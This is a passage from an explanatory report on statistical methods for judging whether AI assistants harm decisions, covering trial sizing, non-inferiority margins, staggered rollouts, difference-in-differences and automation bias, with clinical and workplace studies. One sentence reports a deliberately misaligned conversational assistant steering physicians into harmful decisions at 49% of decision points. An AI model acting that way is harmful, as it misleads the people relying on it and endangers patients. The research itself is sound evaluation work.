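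Agweyu and colleagues' trial was large by the standards of medical AI, but too small to detect a modest increase in treatment failures. For a trial with equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a change and the usual 5% significance level, the number of unrelated patients needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the rate of bad outcomes without the assistant and *p*₁ is the rate with it. The table applies the formula to an assistant that makes bad outcomes a quarter more common. The last column multiplies the result by 1.89 to allow for clustering, with 90 patients per clinician and an intraclass correlation of 0.01.

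| Rate without the assistant | Rate with it | Patients per group, unrelated | Patients per group, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| 2.0% | 2.5% | 13,800 | 26,100 |
| 0.2% | 0.25% | 141,000 | 266,000 |

Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.5% would therefore take about 52,000 patients and 580 clinicians in total. Agweyu and colleagues had fewer than a fifth as many of each. They had planned to detect a much larger effect, a halving of the failure rate, and had assumed a design effect of 1.5.

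Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so an increase from 2.0% to 2.5% would mean 2,000 more treatment failures annually if it applied to all of them. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers considered extending theirs but decided against it because of cost and logistics.

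Errors in the notes are more common, so a trial can detect a change in their frequency with far fewer patients. But the Nigerian results show why an evaluator should not rely on notes alone.

### Deciding in advance how much harm is tolerable

A trial that finds no significant difference does not show that an assistant is harmless, because the trial may have been too small to detect harm. Agweyu and colleagues call AI Consult safe in their abstract but caution later in the article that the lack of observed differences "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence."

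A *non-inferiority trial* deals with this by requiring positive evidence that any harm is small. Before the trial, the evaluator sets a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest tolerable increase in bad outcomes. The assistant passes only if the whole confidence interval for the net effect lies below the margin. Collecting too little data doesn't help the assistant pass, because a small trial produces a wide interval that will usually extend past the margin.

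If the margin for AI Consult had been five extra treatment failures per 1,000 patients, the tool would have passed on the adjusted result, which had an upper limit of one extra failure, but failed on the raw result, which had an upper limit of about seven. The evaluator therefore has to specify both the margin and the method of adjustment in advance. Agweyu and colleagues set no margin, and anyone who chose one now would already know which choices let the tool pass.

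With that margin and a true failure rate of 2.0% in both groups, a trial would need about 12,300 unrelated patients per group for an 80% chance of passing, or 23,300 with the clustering assumed above. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of patients needed.

The size of the margin is a judgment about what patients should have to accept in return for the assistant's other advantages. Five extra return visits per 1,000 patients might be acceptable if the assistant lets a clinic treat many more people, but five extra deaths would not be. A single margin for treatment failure treats both the same, so an evaluator should set a separate, stricter one for deaths and other severe outcomes, even if the trial is too small to show that the assistant meets it.

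Contamination is more dangerous in a trial that checks for harm than in one that looks for a benefit. It makes the groups more alike, so a benefit is harder to find, and a positive result is still believable. But harm is also harder to find, so a harmful assistant is more likely to pass. Suppose an assistant causes six extra failures per 1,000 patients and the margin is five. If its advice reaches a quarter of the control patients through their clinicians' colleagues, the difference between the groups shrinks to 4.5, and the assistant would pass in a large enough trial. The difference also shrinks if people assigned to have the assistant rarely use it. An evaluator who wants to show that an assistant is safe therefore has more reason to randomize whole sites, despite the cost, and to make sure that the people who have the assistant use it.

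## Using a staggered rollout as the comparison

In a *staggered rollout*, groups get the assistant at different dates, and the groups still waiting show roughly what would have happened without it. Many organizations already introduce assistants this way because they have too few trainers or licenses to start everywhere at once. Randomizing whole sites is expensive, and few organizations will withhold an assistant from half their sites just to measure its effect.

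If no sites are still waiting for the tool, an evaluator can only compare each site with its own past, and other things may have changed in the meantime. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of research on such tools, describes an evaluation by Verma and colleagues that made the before-and-after comparison first alone and then with a comparison group. Mortality appeared lower after a hospital alert was introduced, but once the researchers allowed for the change in the comparison group, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

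### Difference-in-differences

Suppose some clinics get an assistant in July while others wait until the following year. The table shows the share of decisions with a serious error.

| | Before July | After July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics with the assistant | 12% | 9% | −3 points |
| Clinics still waiting | 11% | 10% | −1 point |
| Difference between the changes | | | −2 points |

*Difference-in-differences* is the change in the group that got the assistant minus the change in the group that had not yet got it:

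(9 − 12) − (10 − 11) = −2

The waiting clinics improved by one point without the assistant, so the first clinics would probably have done the same, going from 12% to 11%. Their actual rate was 9%, two points below that 11% baseline. A before-and-after comparison would make the assistant's effect look like three points. Comparing only the final rates would make it look like one point, because that ignores the first clinics' higher starting error rate.

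The calculation relies on the *parallel-trends assumption* that both groups' error rates would have changed by the same amount without the assistant, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can check this directly, because it concerns a potential outcome that never occurred, but an evaluator can check whether the two groups' error rates changed by similar amounts before the rollout. If the first clinics' error rates in the three quarters before July were 14%, 13% and 12%, while the waiting clinics stayed at 11%, the gap was already closing by one percentage point each quarter. It would probably have closed by another point anyway, so the assistant's estimated effect is a reduction of about one point instead of two.

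Researchers call this a *pre-trend test*. Passing it makes parallel trends more plausible but doesn't prove them. With few clinics, the test can easily miss a real difference in trends, and it cannot detect anything else that changes on the day a clinic starts using the assistant.

The assumption also depends on whether the change is measured in points or as a percentage. The waiting clinics' error rate fell by one point, which is 9% of its starting level. If the first clinics' rate would also have fallen by 9%, their baseline is 10.9% and the effect is −1.9 points. The two answers are close here, but they can differ a lot when the groups' starting rates are far apart.

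### Stepped-wedge trials

In a *stepped-wedge trial*, groups switch to the assistant in random order. All of them start without it and all have it by the end. *Automated screening for clinically ascertained loss of cerebral functions* gives as an advantage of this design that no hospital has to miss out. The University of Wisconsin's hospitals chose it to test an AI scribe, which drafts a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient, because they could not give the scribe to every clinician at once (*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes the planning). Wards can also give up a tool at random dates, as in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*.

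Randomizing the rollout order makes parallel trends a reasonable assumption, apart from chance differences. But the evaluator still has to adjust for time, because most unassisted cases come early in the trial and most assisted ones come late.

A German trial shows how much this can matter. *Leveraging electronic medical records to evaluate a computerized decision support system* (Palm, Alaid and colleagues, 2025) tested an interactive decision tree that helps doctors treat patients with staphylococcus bacteria in their blood. The tree follows fixed rules and is much simpler than a language model. The researchers randomly assigned 134 wards in five university hospitals to start using it at one of nine dates, six weeks to two months apart.

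| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,026 | 2,030 |
| Died in hospital, raw rate | 26% | 28% |
| Died in hospital, adjusted for time and ward | 28% | 25% |

The tool looks harmful in the raw rates but helpful after adjustment. The trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so patients who arrived later may have been at higher risk with or without the tool. The adjusted difference in hospital deaths was −3 points, with a 90% interval from −6 to 0, so the tool passed the non-inferiority test, which had a margin of five points. It did not pass for death or relapse within 90 days among patients with the more dangerous *Staphylococcus aureus*, where the interval ran from −11 to +6 points.

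Even the pass is weak evidence of safety, because few doctors seem to have used the tool. Of 40 who answered a survey, 19 had used it, and 16 of those used it in only about a quarter of their cases. Doctors also moved between wards with and without the tool. Both problems could hide harm. The share of *Staphylococcus aureus* patients who saw an infection specialist was 65% without the tool and 51% with it. Specialists were busy with COVID-19, which may explain the drop, but a tool that led doctors to skip the specialist could do harm even if its advice was sound.

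Stepped-wedge trials of newer AI have mostly measured workload. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that AI scribes saved clinicians 0.36 hours of documentation a day without making their notes worse. A trial more relevant to bad decisions tested an AI alert for cardiac arrest in four South Korean hospitals. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* reports that the trial finished recruiting patients in March 2026 and that its researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027.

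### Why early adopters make poor controls

Comparing groups that are just starting to use the assistant with groups that already have it gives a misleading estimate if the assistant's effect changes over time. An evaluator may be drawn to this comparison late in a rollout, when most groups already have the assistant. Suppose the assistant causes one extra error per 100 decisions at first and three later, as people check its advice less. The table shows the extra errors it causes, in percentage points, just before and just after the late adopters start.

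| | Before the late adopters start | After they start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late adopters | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Early adopters | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Late minus early | | | −1 |

The assistant raised the late adopters' error rate by one point, but this comparison makes it look as if the assistant lowered it by one point. Harm among the early adopters was growing, and the effect is calculated as if that growth would have happened to everyone.

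For a long time, researchers analyzed staggered rollouts with a regression, known as *two-way fixed effects*, that makes this comparison automatically. It estimates one constant for each group, one for each period and a single effect of the assistant. In an example with three equal periods, nobody has the assistant in the first, the early adopters have it in the second and both groups have it in the third. The regression averages a valid comparison, of early adopters with those still waiting (+1), and the faulty one (−1), so it estimates an effect of zero even though the assistant did harm wherever people used it. If the early adopters' harm had grown to five points instead of three, the estimate would be −1. *Not a Sip*, a study of drink-driving laws, gives this as a reason to avoid the regression, which can produce a negative estimate even when every individual effect is positive.

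A related mistake is to start measuring after some people already have the tool. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compares users and non-users of an AI scribe in emergency departments. In the "before" period, two or three pilot clinicians were already using the scribe and finished their notes 8.61 hours sooner than their colleagues. After the wider rollout, users finished 3.55 hours sooner than non-users. Difference-in-differences gives −3.55 − (−8.61) = +5.06 hours. This is how much smaller the users' lead was after the rollout than in the pilot, but it could be misread as a delay caused by the scribe. The change was also not statistically significant.

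#### The remedies

Callaway and Sant'Anna, in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), estimate a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period. They compare the group's change since just before it adopted with the change among those who never adopt or have not adopted yet. The evaluator can then average these effects by time since adoption to see whether harm grows.

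Sun and Abraham, in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018), keep the regression but let each group of adopters have its own effect at each point after adoption. They then average these effects, weighted by group size. Their controls are those who never adopt or, if everyone eventually does, the last group to adopt, using data from before it starts. Those who never adopt are the simplest controls, but *Guide to recent advances in difference-in-differences methodology for population health studies* advises using groups that are still waiting to adopt if the never-adopters are too different from the adopters.

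Neither method can supply a baseline once no group is still waiting for the assistant. In the three-period example, both would find the one extra error per 100 decisions in the second period, but neither could find the three extra errors per 100 in the third. *An AI-Powered Precision Patient Tracking System for Interdepartmental Patient Identification and Recall* describes a hospital where all nine departments had adopted an AI tool by October 2025. The researchers could estimate its effects only up to September, at most six months after a department adopted it. To measure harm that takes longer to appear, an organization has to keep some groups waiting longer.

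### Customer-support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies during text chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. The rollout took place mainly in the fall and winter of 2020–21. Two people ran all the training, so only a few agents could start at a time. Managers put members of the same team in different sessions to avoid disrupting service.

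Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Much of that gap predated the assistant, because the agents managers chose to receive it were already resolving 2.0 an hour. After adjusting for differences between agents and for their time in the job, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the assistant raised the rate by 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%. The methods of Sun and Abraham and of Callaway and Sant'Anna gave similar results.

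On average, service did not get worse as agents got faster. The share of problems resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, and customer satisfaction barely changed. But among the most skilled fifth of agents, both measures fell by small but statistically significant amounts. The researchers suggest that the AI's recommendations may have distracted these agents or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

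*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found a similar pattern. When agents in the top fifth used an AI assistant, their customers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back within ten minutes, a sign that the first answer had not solved the problem. The other agents showed no significant change. Looking only at the average in either company, an employer would miss the people whose work got worse.

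### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the study of the AI code editor Cursor mentioned earlier, used an unplanned staggered rollout. It identified 806 open-source projects containing Cursor's configuration files and took the date of the first such file as each project's adoption date. It matched these with 1,380 projects that had a similar recent history but never visibly adopted Cursor.

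To avoid the problem with early adopters, they fitted a model using only data from months when projects weren't using Cursor, including the adopters' earlier months. The model then predicted how each adopter would have developed without Cursor. All five measures passed the pre-trend test.

| | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +3%, not significant |
| Lines of code added | +29% |
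| Warnings from automated checks | +30% |
| Code complexity | +42% |
| Duplicated code | +7%, not significant |

The gain in speed disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. A team that evaluated Cursor after its first month would have seen a burst of new code and little of the downside.

A larger program produces more warnings. In a second analysis that held the amount of code constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. He and colleagues conclude that much of the increase in warnings came from writing more code faster. The rise in complexity is therefore better evidence that Cursor made the code itself worse, although the complexity measure was designed for code that people write and may matter less when an AI maintains the code.

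The baseline here is usual practice, which included other AI tools. The researchers found possible traces of such tools in 382 of the 806 projects, and the effects were somewhat larger in the rest. The projects also chose when to adopt Cursor. A team about to start a major rewrite might install Cursor for it, and the rewrite would have added code and complexity even without Cursor. A pre-trend test cannot detect this, because the rewrite and the adoption start at the same time.

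### Stroke software in England

Some stroke patients need a thrombectomy, in which a doctor removes a clot from an artery in the brain. Brainomix 360 Stroke analyzes brain scans to help hospitals identify these patients. In *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues compared 26 hospitals that introduced the software with England's 81 other stroke hospitals.

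| Share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy | January 2019 to February 2020 | January 2022 to February 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 hospitals with the software | 2.3% | 4.6% | +2.3 points |
| 81 other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% | +1.0 point |

NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) highlights the doubling at the first group of hospitals, but the rate also rose by more than 60% at the others. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 1.3 percentage points. If the rate would have grown by the same proportion in both groups without the AI, the baseline is 3.7% and the effect is about 0.9 percentage points. The researchers' analysis used odds, which rose 1.24 times as much in the first group (95% interval 1.08 to 1.43).

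By the end of February 2023, 56 of the 81 comparison hospitals had some AI software for strokes, up from five three years earlier. If such software leads to more thrombectomies, its use in those hospitals makes the estimate too low. But the estimate could be too high if the 26 hospitals were expanding their stroke services for other reasons.

Nagaratnam and colleagues also compared patients within the 26 hospitals. Of those whose scans the software had analyzed, 5.9% had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the rest. This is weaker evidence, even after adjustment for recorded differences, because doctors may have been more likely to use the software when they suspected a large clot. The study counted treatments and did not check whether each was the right decision. But up to 15% of stroke patients may be eligible for a thrombectomy, so many of the extra procedures were probably appropriate.

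NHS England extended AI software to every stroke center in the country in summer 2024, so no English hospital can now serve as an unexposed comparison for a later version.

### Outages and bans

Outages and bans take an assistant away from people who normally have it, usually for reasons unrelated to their cases. In September 2020, an engineer testing the customer-support assistant accidentally crashed it, and for a while almost no chats received suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used several such outages to see how agents worked without the assistant.

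During outages, agents finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they got the assistant, compared with 10% to 15% faster when it was working. The improvement during outages was small for agents who had used the assistant for a month and larger after three, and it appeared only among those who had followed its suggestions closely. These agents seem to have learned from the assistant. The estimates are imprecise because outages were rare, and the researchers knew only how long these chats took, not whether they solved the customer's problem.

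An outage shows how experienced users manage without the assistant, which differs from how they would have worked if they had never had it. An evaluator who compared chats during outages with ordinary assisted chats would conclude that the assistant saved no time. If users had become dependent on the assistant instead of learning from it, the same comparison would make the assistant look more useful than it was.

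Interruptions can also provide evidence about errors. In *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, a hospital switched its AI on and off on alternate days, and technical failures added some unplanned gaps. Doctors had to revise the diagnosis the next day in 15 of 262 cases with AI (5.7%) and 35 of 405 without it (8.6%). The ratio of the rates was 0.66 (95% interval 0.37 to 1.19), so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers counted cases during failures as cases without AI. If failures were more common on busy nights, this would make the AI look better than it was. Comparing days by the original schedule would avoid the problem.

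A larger experiment began on March 31, 2023, when Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns and OpenAI blocked Italian users. Researchers compared programmers in Italy with those in other countries, using records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that Italian programmers were less likely to release software for two business days and then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports no systematic change in experienced programmers' overall output, but small declines in routine tasks such as debugging. It also reports that less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in those two days.

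A change that lasts two days may reflect the disruption more than the value of ChatGPT, and people could get around the ban with a VPN. These studies also mainly measure activity, so they provide little evidence of whether the programmers made better or worse decisions. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses a stronger design that compares Italy with France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. Any change the ban caused should reverse once access returns, unless people have learned new habits.

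### Other changes during a rollout

Any other change that coincides with the assistant's introduction can distort difference-in-differences, unless it affects the waiting groups equally. A new national guideline would reach all the clinics in the July example and largely cancel out. But if the first clinics also hired an extra nurse in July, and the nurse prevented one error per 100 decisions, the assistant would account for only one of the two points. Evaluators should keep a dated record of changes in staffing, training and rules at every site, including those still waiting.

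The assistant can also change how many errors people record. Suppose the true error rate stays at 10%, but reviewers find 80% of the errors in ordinary notes and 95% in the fuller notes that people write with the assistant. Recorded errors rise from 8% to 9.5%, so the assistant appears to have made decisions worse even though the true error rate hasn't changed. A laboratory result or a second examination is a safer way to measure errors because it doesn't depend on what the assistant's user wrote down.

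Volunteers are often the first to use an assistant. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how physicians at Stanford decided for themselves whether to adopt an AI scribe and which patients to use it for. Difference-in-differences removes a constant difference in skill between volunteers and others, but not a difference in how fast they are improving. Comparing early volunteers with later ones often helps, because the two groups are probably more alike than early volunteers and people who never volunteered. Managers can create a similar problem by sending the assistant first to clinics that have just had a bad quarter. If the first clinics' usual error rate was 11% and the 12% before July was a temporary rise, half of the apparent two-point benefit would have occurred without the assistant.

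Finally, the assistant may change during the rollout. The English hospitals upgraded their stroke software during the study, and Cursor made its more autonomous agent mode the default in February 2025, while projects were still adopting Cursor. He and colleagues got similar results for projects that adopted it before the change and those that adopted it after. The customer-support agents who started later received a newer version of their assistant, and their first-month gains matched those of agents who started earlier.

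If harm grows after several months, people may be relying on the assistant too much, or an update may have made its advice worse. A staggered rollout can help separate these explanations, because an update reaches everyone on the same date while each group has had the assistant for a different length of time. An evaluator can compare clinics whose second month of use came before the update with clinics whose second month of use came after it. This requires a record of which version gave each piece of advice.

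## Separating automation bias from ordinary error

If people make more errors after they get an assistant, they may be trusting it too much, which is called automation bias. They make an *error of commission* when they follow wrong advice, and an *error of omission* when they miss a problem because the assistant did not flag it. A doctor who withholds a useful drug because the assistant advised against it has made an error of commission, even though the mistake was not to act. A radiologist who reports a fractured arm but misses a dislocated shoulder that the assistant did not flag may have made an error of omission.

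Both definitions depend on a cause that nobody can observe. When a doctor's wrong diagnosis matches the assistant's wrong suggestion, the doctor may have followed the suggestion, or the same misleading symptoms may have led both to the same error, in which case the doctor would have made it alone. To tell how much of the error is automation bias, an evaluator needs to know how often people get the same cases wrong without the assistant.

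### Calculating the excess errors

Suppose an assistant gives the right advice in 85 of every 100 cases. The table compares people who have the assistant with people who work on the same cases without it.

| | Cases | Right unaided | Right with the assistant | Errors unaided | Errors with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 85 | 77.6% | 90% | 19 | 8.5 |
| Advice is wrong | 15 | 60% | 40% | 6 | 9 |
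| All cases | 100 | 75% | 82.5% | 25 | 17.5 |

Nine errors follow wrong advice, but six would be expected without the advice, so three are excess. Attributing all nine to automation bias would overstate its effect threefold. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5%, so an auditor who looked only at that figure would miss the bias.

The unaided error rate has to come from the same cases because the cases the assistant gets wrong tend to be harder for people too. If the evaluator applied the overall unaided error rate of 25% to the 15 cases with wrong advice, the expected number of errors would be 3.75 instead of 6, and the apparent excess would be 5.25.

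The three excess errors are also a net figure, because wrong advice could occasionally prompt someone to think again and find the right answer. If that happened twice, the advice must have misled five people. This is probably rare, so the excess is usually a reasonable estimate of the number misled. It also gives a starting point for judging a single error.

If *q* is the share of cases with right advice, *g* is the gain in accuracy when the advice is right and *l* is the loss when it is wrong, the overall change in accuracy is:

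*qg* − (1 − *q*)*l*

Here that is 0.85 × 12.4 − 0.15 × 20, or about 7.5 percentage points. The assistant lowers overall accuracy if *q* is below *l*/(*g* + *l*), which is 62% in this example. That threshold assumes people would follow the advice just as readily if it were wrong more often, but they would probably become more careful.

### An assistant's own mistakes

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the study described at the start, allows this calculation to be done with mistakes the assistant really made. In its control consultations, the assistant's suggestions were hidden. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis was right. The split is calculated from the published totals, assuming that a correct diagnosis always matched a correct suggestion.

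| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Suggestion was wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| All consultations | 61 of 120 (51%) | 79 of 140 (56%) |

Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion were right in six of 51 consultations. If they had been right as often as when such suggestions were hidden, they would have been right in about 15, so there were about nine excess errors. By the same method, right suggestions added about 16 correct diagnoses. The assistant therefore seems to have helped more often than it misled, but the numbers are small, and the study found no statistically significant difference in first diagnoses overall.

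The two sets of wrong suggestions may also come from somewhat different cases. The assistant listened to the conversation, and doctors who could see its suggestions may have asked the patient different questions, which would have changed what it suggested. An assistant that reads a fixed input, such as an X-ray, avoids this problem because its advice is the same whether or not anyone sees it.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases and did not let doctors look anything up, so neither the assistant's error rate nor the doctors' unaided accuracy reflects ordinary practice. They report that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest, using a looser measure that accepted any of three diagnoses. This doesn't show that automation bias mainly affects easy cases, because the researchers ranked the cases by how well the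 unassisted doctors did on them, with an average of only three unassisted consultations per case. A case that all three happened to get right counted as easy, and doctors with the assistant could then only match them or do worse. A separate group of doctors should rate the difficulty instead.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

A good assistant may make too few mistakes for a small trial to study, so researchers often add some deliberately. Only some of these trials measured how people did without an assistant.

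#### A trial with an unaided baseline

In 2022 and early 2023, before doctors commonly used language models, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 American hospital clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older.

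| | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The explanation was a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. It could reveal that the model was responding to something irrelevant, such as an old patient's low bone density, but it did not significantly reduce the damage.

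The trial had no separate group without AI, but the two unaided cases provide a baseline, which shows that biased predictions made clinicians less accurate than they were alone. Those cases always came first, so practice or fatigue could also have changed accuracy in the later ones. This might explain much of a three-point gain but is unlikely to explain an 11-point drop.

#### A trial without one

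Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the reasoning at 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

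If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the raw difference of 11.6 points comes entirely from the other three, where their scores must have differed by about 23 points. That is a large effect, especially since consulting the AI was optional and only about 70% of physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

However, nobody in the trial worked without an assistant. The assistant, which was wrong half the time, made these physicians worse if they would have scored 80% alone, but better if they would have scored 65%. The trial shows that errors in the advice lower physicians' scores, but not that they lower them below the unaided level. For a hospital choosing between this assistant and none, only a drop below that level would count as automation bias.

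When a trial compares correct advice with wrong advice, part of the difference in accuracy may be help that the wrong-advice group did not get. Suppose people are right on 60% of a set of cases when working alone, 80% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. The trial would find a gap of 40 percentage points, but only 20 of those are harm relative to working alone. The other 20 are the benefit of correct advice.

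#### Wrong labels on patients

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice an AI's mistakes if they could see the results of their decisions. In two experiments, 223 physicians treated a series of 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to the patients' actual sensitivity. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

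| | Drug works equally well for all | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
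| Average rating for "barely sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The two kinds of patient differed only in their label, so the label must have caused the difference in treatment. When the drug worked, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients could be expected to recover, compared with 48% of the others.

But no group of physicians saw patients without labels, so the experiments can't show whether the labels did harm overall. When the drug worked, physicians gave it to 72.5% of all patients. If they had treated the same share without labels, just as many patients would have recovered, though not the same ones. Physicians might also have believed in the useless drug without labels, because 70% of the patients who took it got better.

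It is also unclear how much the mention of AI mattered, because members of the public behaved in much the same way in an earlier version of the experiment that did not attribute the labels to an AI. Vinas and colleagues add that physicians who know nothing about a disease may reasonably follow a classification they have no particular reason to doubt. That is a fair defense of the physicians' first few decisions, but a weaker one of the ratings they gave after seeing 60 patients.

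*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians made harmful decisions at 49% of targeted decision points with a deliberately misaligned assistant and at 2% with an aligned one.

### Why planted errors exaggerate everyday harm

Planted errors measure *susceptibility*, or how likely people are to go wrong when the advice is wrong. The harm an assistant does in practice also depends on how often its advice is wrong. In the invented example, the assistant raises accuracy by 7.5 points when 15% of its advice is wrong. If the advice were wrong in half the cases, as in Qazi and colleagues' flawed-advice group, and people responded the same way, accuracy would fall by 3.8 points.

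Jabbour and colleagues' results can be weighted in the same way. Without explanations, the standard model added 2.9 points and the biased model subtracted 11.3, so the effects would cancel out if about one patient in five got a biased prediction. To tell whether the AI was doing more harm than good, a hospital would need to know how often patients get biased predictions, which the trial was not designed to measure.

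Planted errors may also be more damaging than natural ones, because researchers can put them in cases that the AI would have got right. Those cases tend to be easier for people as well, so accuracy can fall further. In the invented example, people working alone are right in 77.6% of the cases where the assistant's advice is right, but in only 60% of the cases where it is wrong. If a planted error pulled accuracy down to 40% in either kind of case, the loss would be about 38 points in the easier cases and 20 in the harder ones. However, an experiment would understate susceptibility if the planted errors were more obvious than real ones, or if participants became suspicious after seeing several. An hour-long experiment also misses any increase in reliance as people get used to the assistant.

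A developer can use planted errors to compare two designs, for example to see whether a warning makes people check more. To estimate harm in use, an evaluator should collect a random sample of the assistant's real advice, have experts find the mistakes, and give those cases to people with and without the assistant.

### Recording a judgment before showing the advice

An evaluator can also record people's decisions before showing them the advice, as in the study of ear images, so that each case has its own baseline.

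*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) used this design with general practitioners diagnosing skin lesions. When the supposed AI was right, correct diagnoses rose by 13.2 points in one set of cases and 16.5 in another. When it was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points, but the doctors' confidence still rose by 5.7. A doctor's confidence after seeing the advice is therefore poor evidence that the advice was right.

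Asking people whether the AI influenced them is a poor way to tell whether it made their decisions worse. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so the ratings indicated a change in accuracy but not its direction.

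The health workers in Abaluck and colleagues' Nigerian study noticed even less. They reported an error in the language model's feedback for 0.5% of patients, perhaps partly because reporting one meant extra paperwork. But physicians who had examined the same patients judged the revised plan more harmful than the unaided plan for about 26% of patients, and less harmful for about 29%. Some of those judgments will be noise, as the physicians were harsher on whichever plan they read first. An evaluator who always presented the unaided plan first would therefore make the assistant look better than it was. A software fault caused this ordering during the study's first weeks, and the researchers left those visits out of the physicians' ratings.

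#### The Stanford trial

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested how the order of human and AI judgments affects diagnosis. Seventy American physicians worked on up to six written cases in an hour with a customized version of GPT-4. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical references, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could read the AI's analysis before answering.

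| | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI-second group, before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| AI-second group, final answers | 82% |
| AI-first group, final answers | 85% |

The 75% is the trial's unaided baseline. There is little sign that these physicians tried less hard at first because they expected the AI's help. An earlier trial that used the same cases had a real control group, whose median score was 74%. But the two trials tested different physicians, and fewer of those in the later trial were new to generative AI.

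For the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most to a patient, scores in the AI-second group rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 fell by a single point out of four. Not all of these changes are due to the advice, because people sometimes change their answers on a second look without any help. To measure that, a trial would need another group who get a second look but no advice. Hayden and colleagues' exercise also lacks such a group.

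#### How the recording changes what it measures

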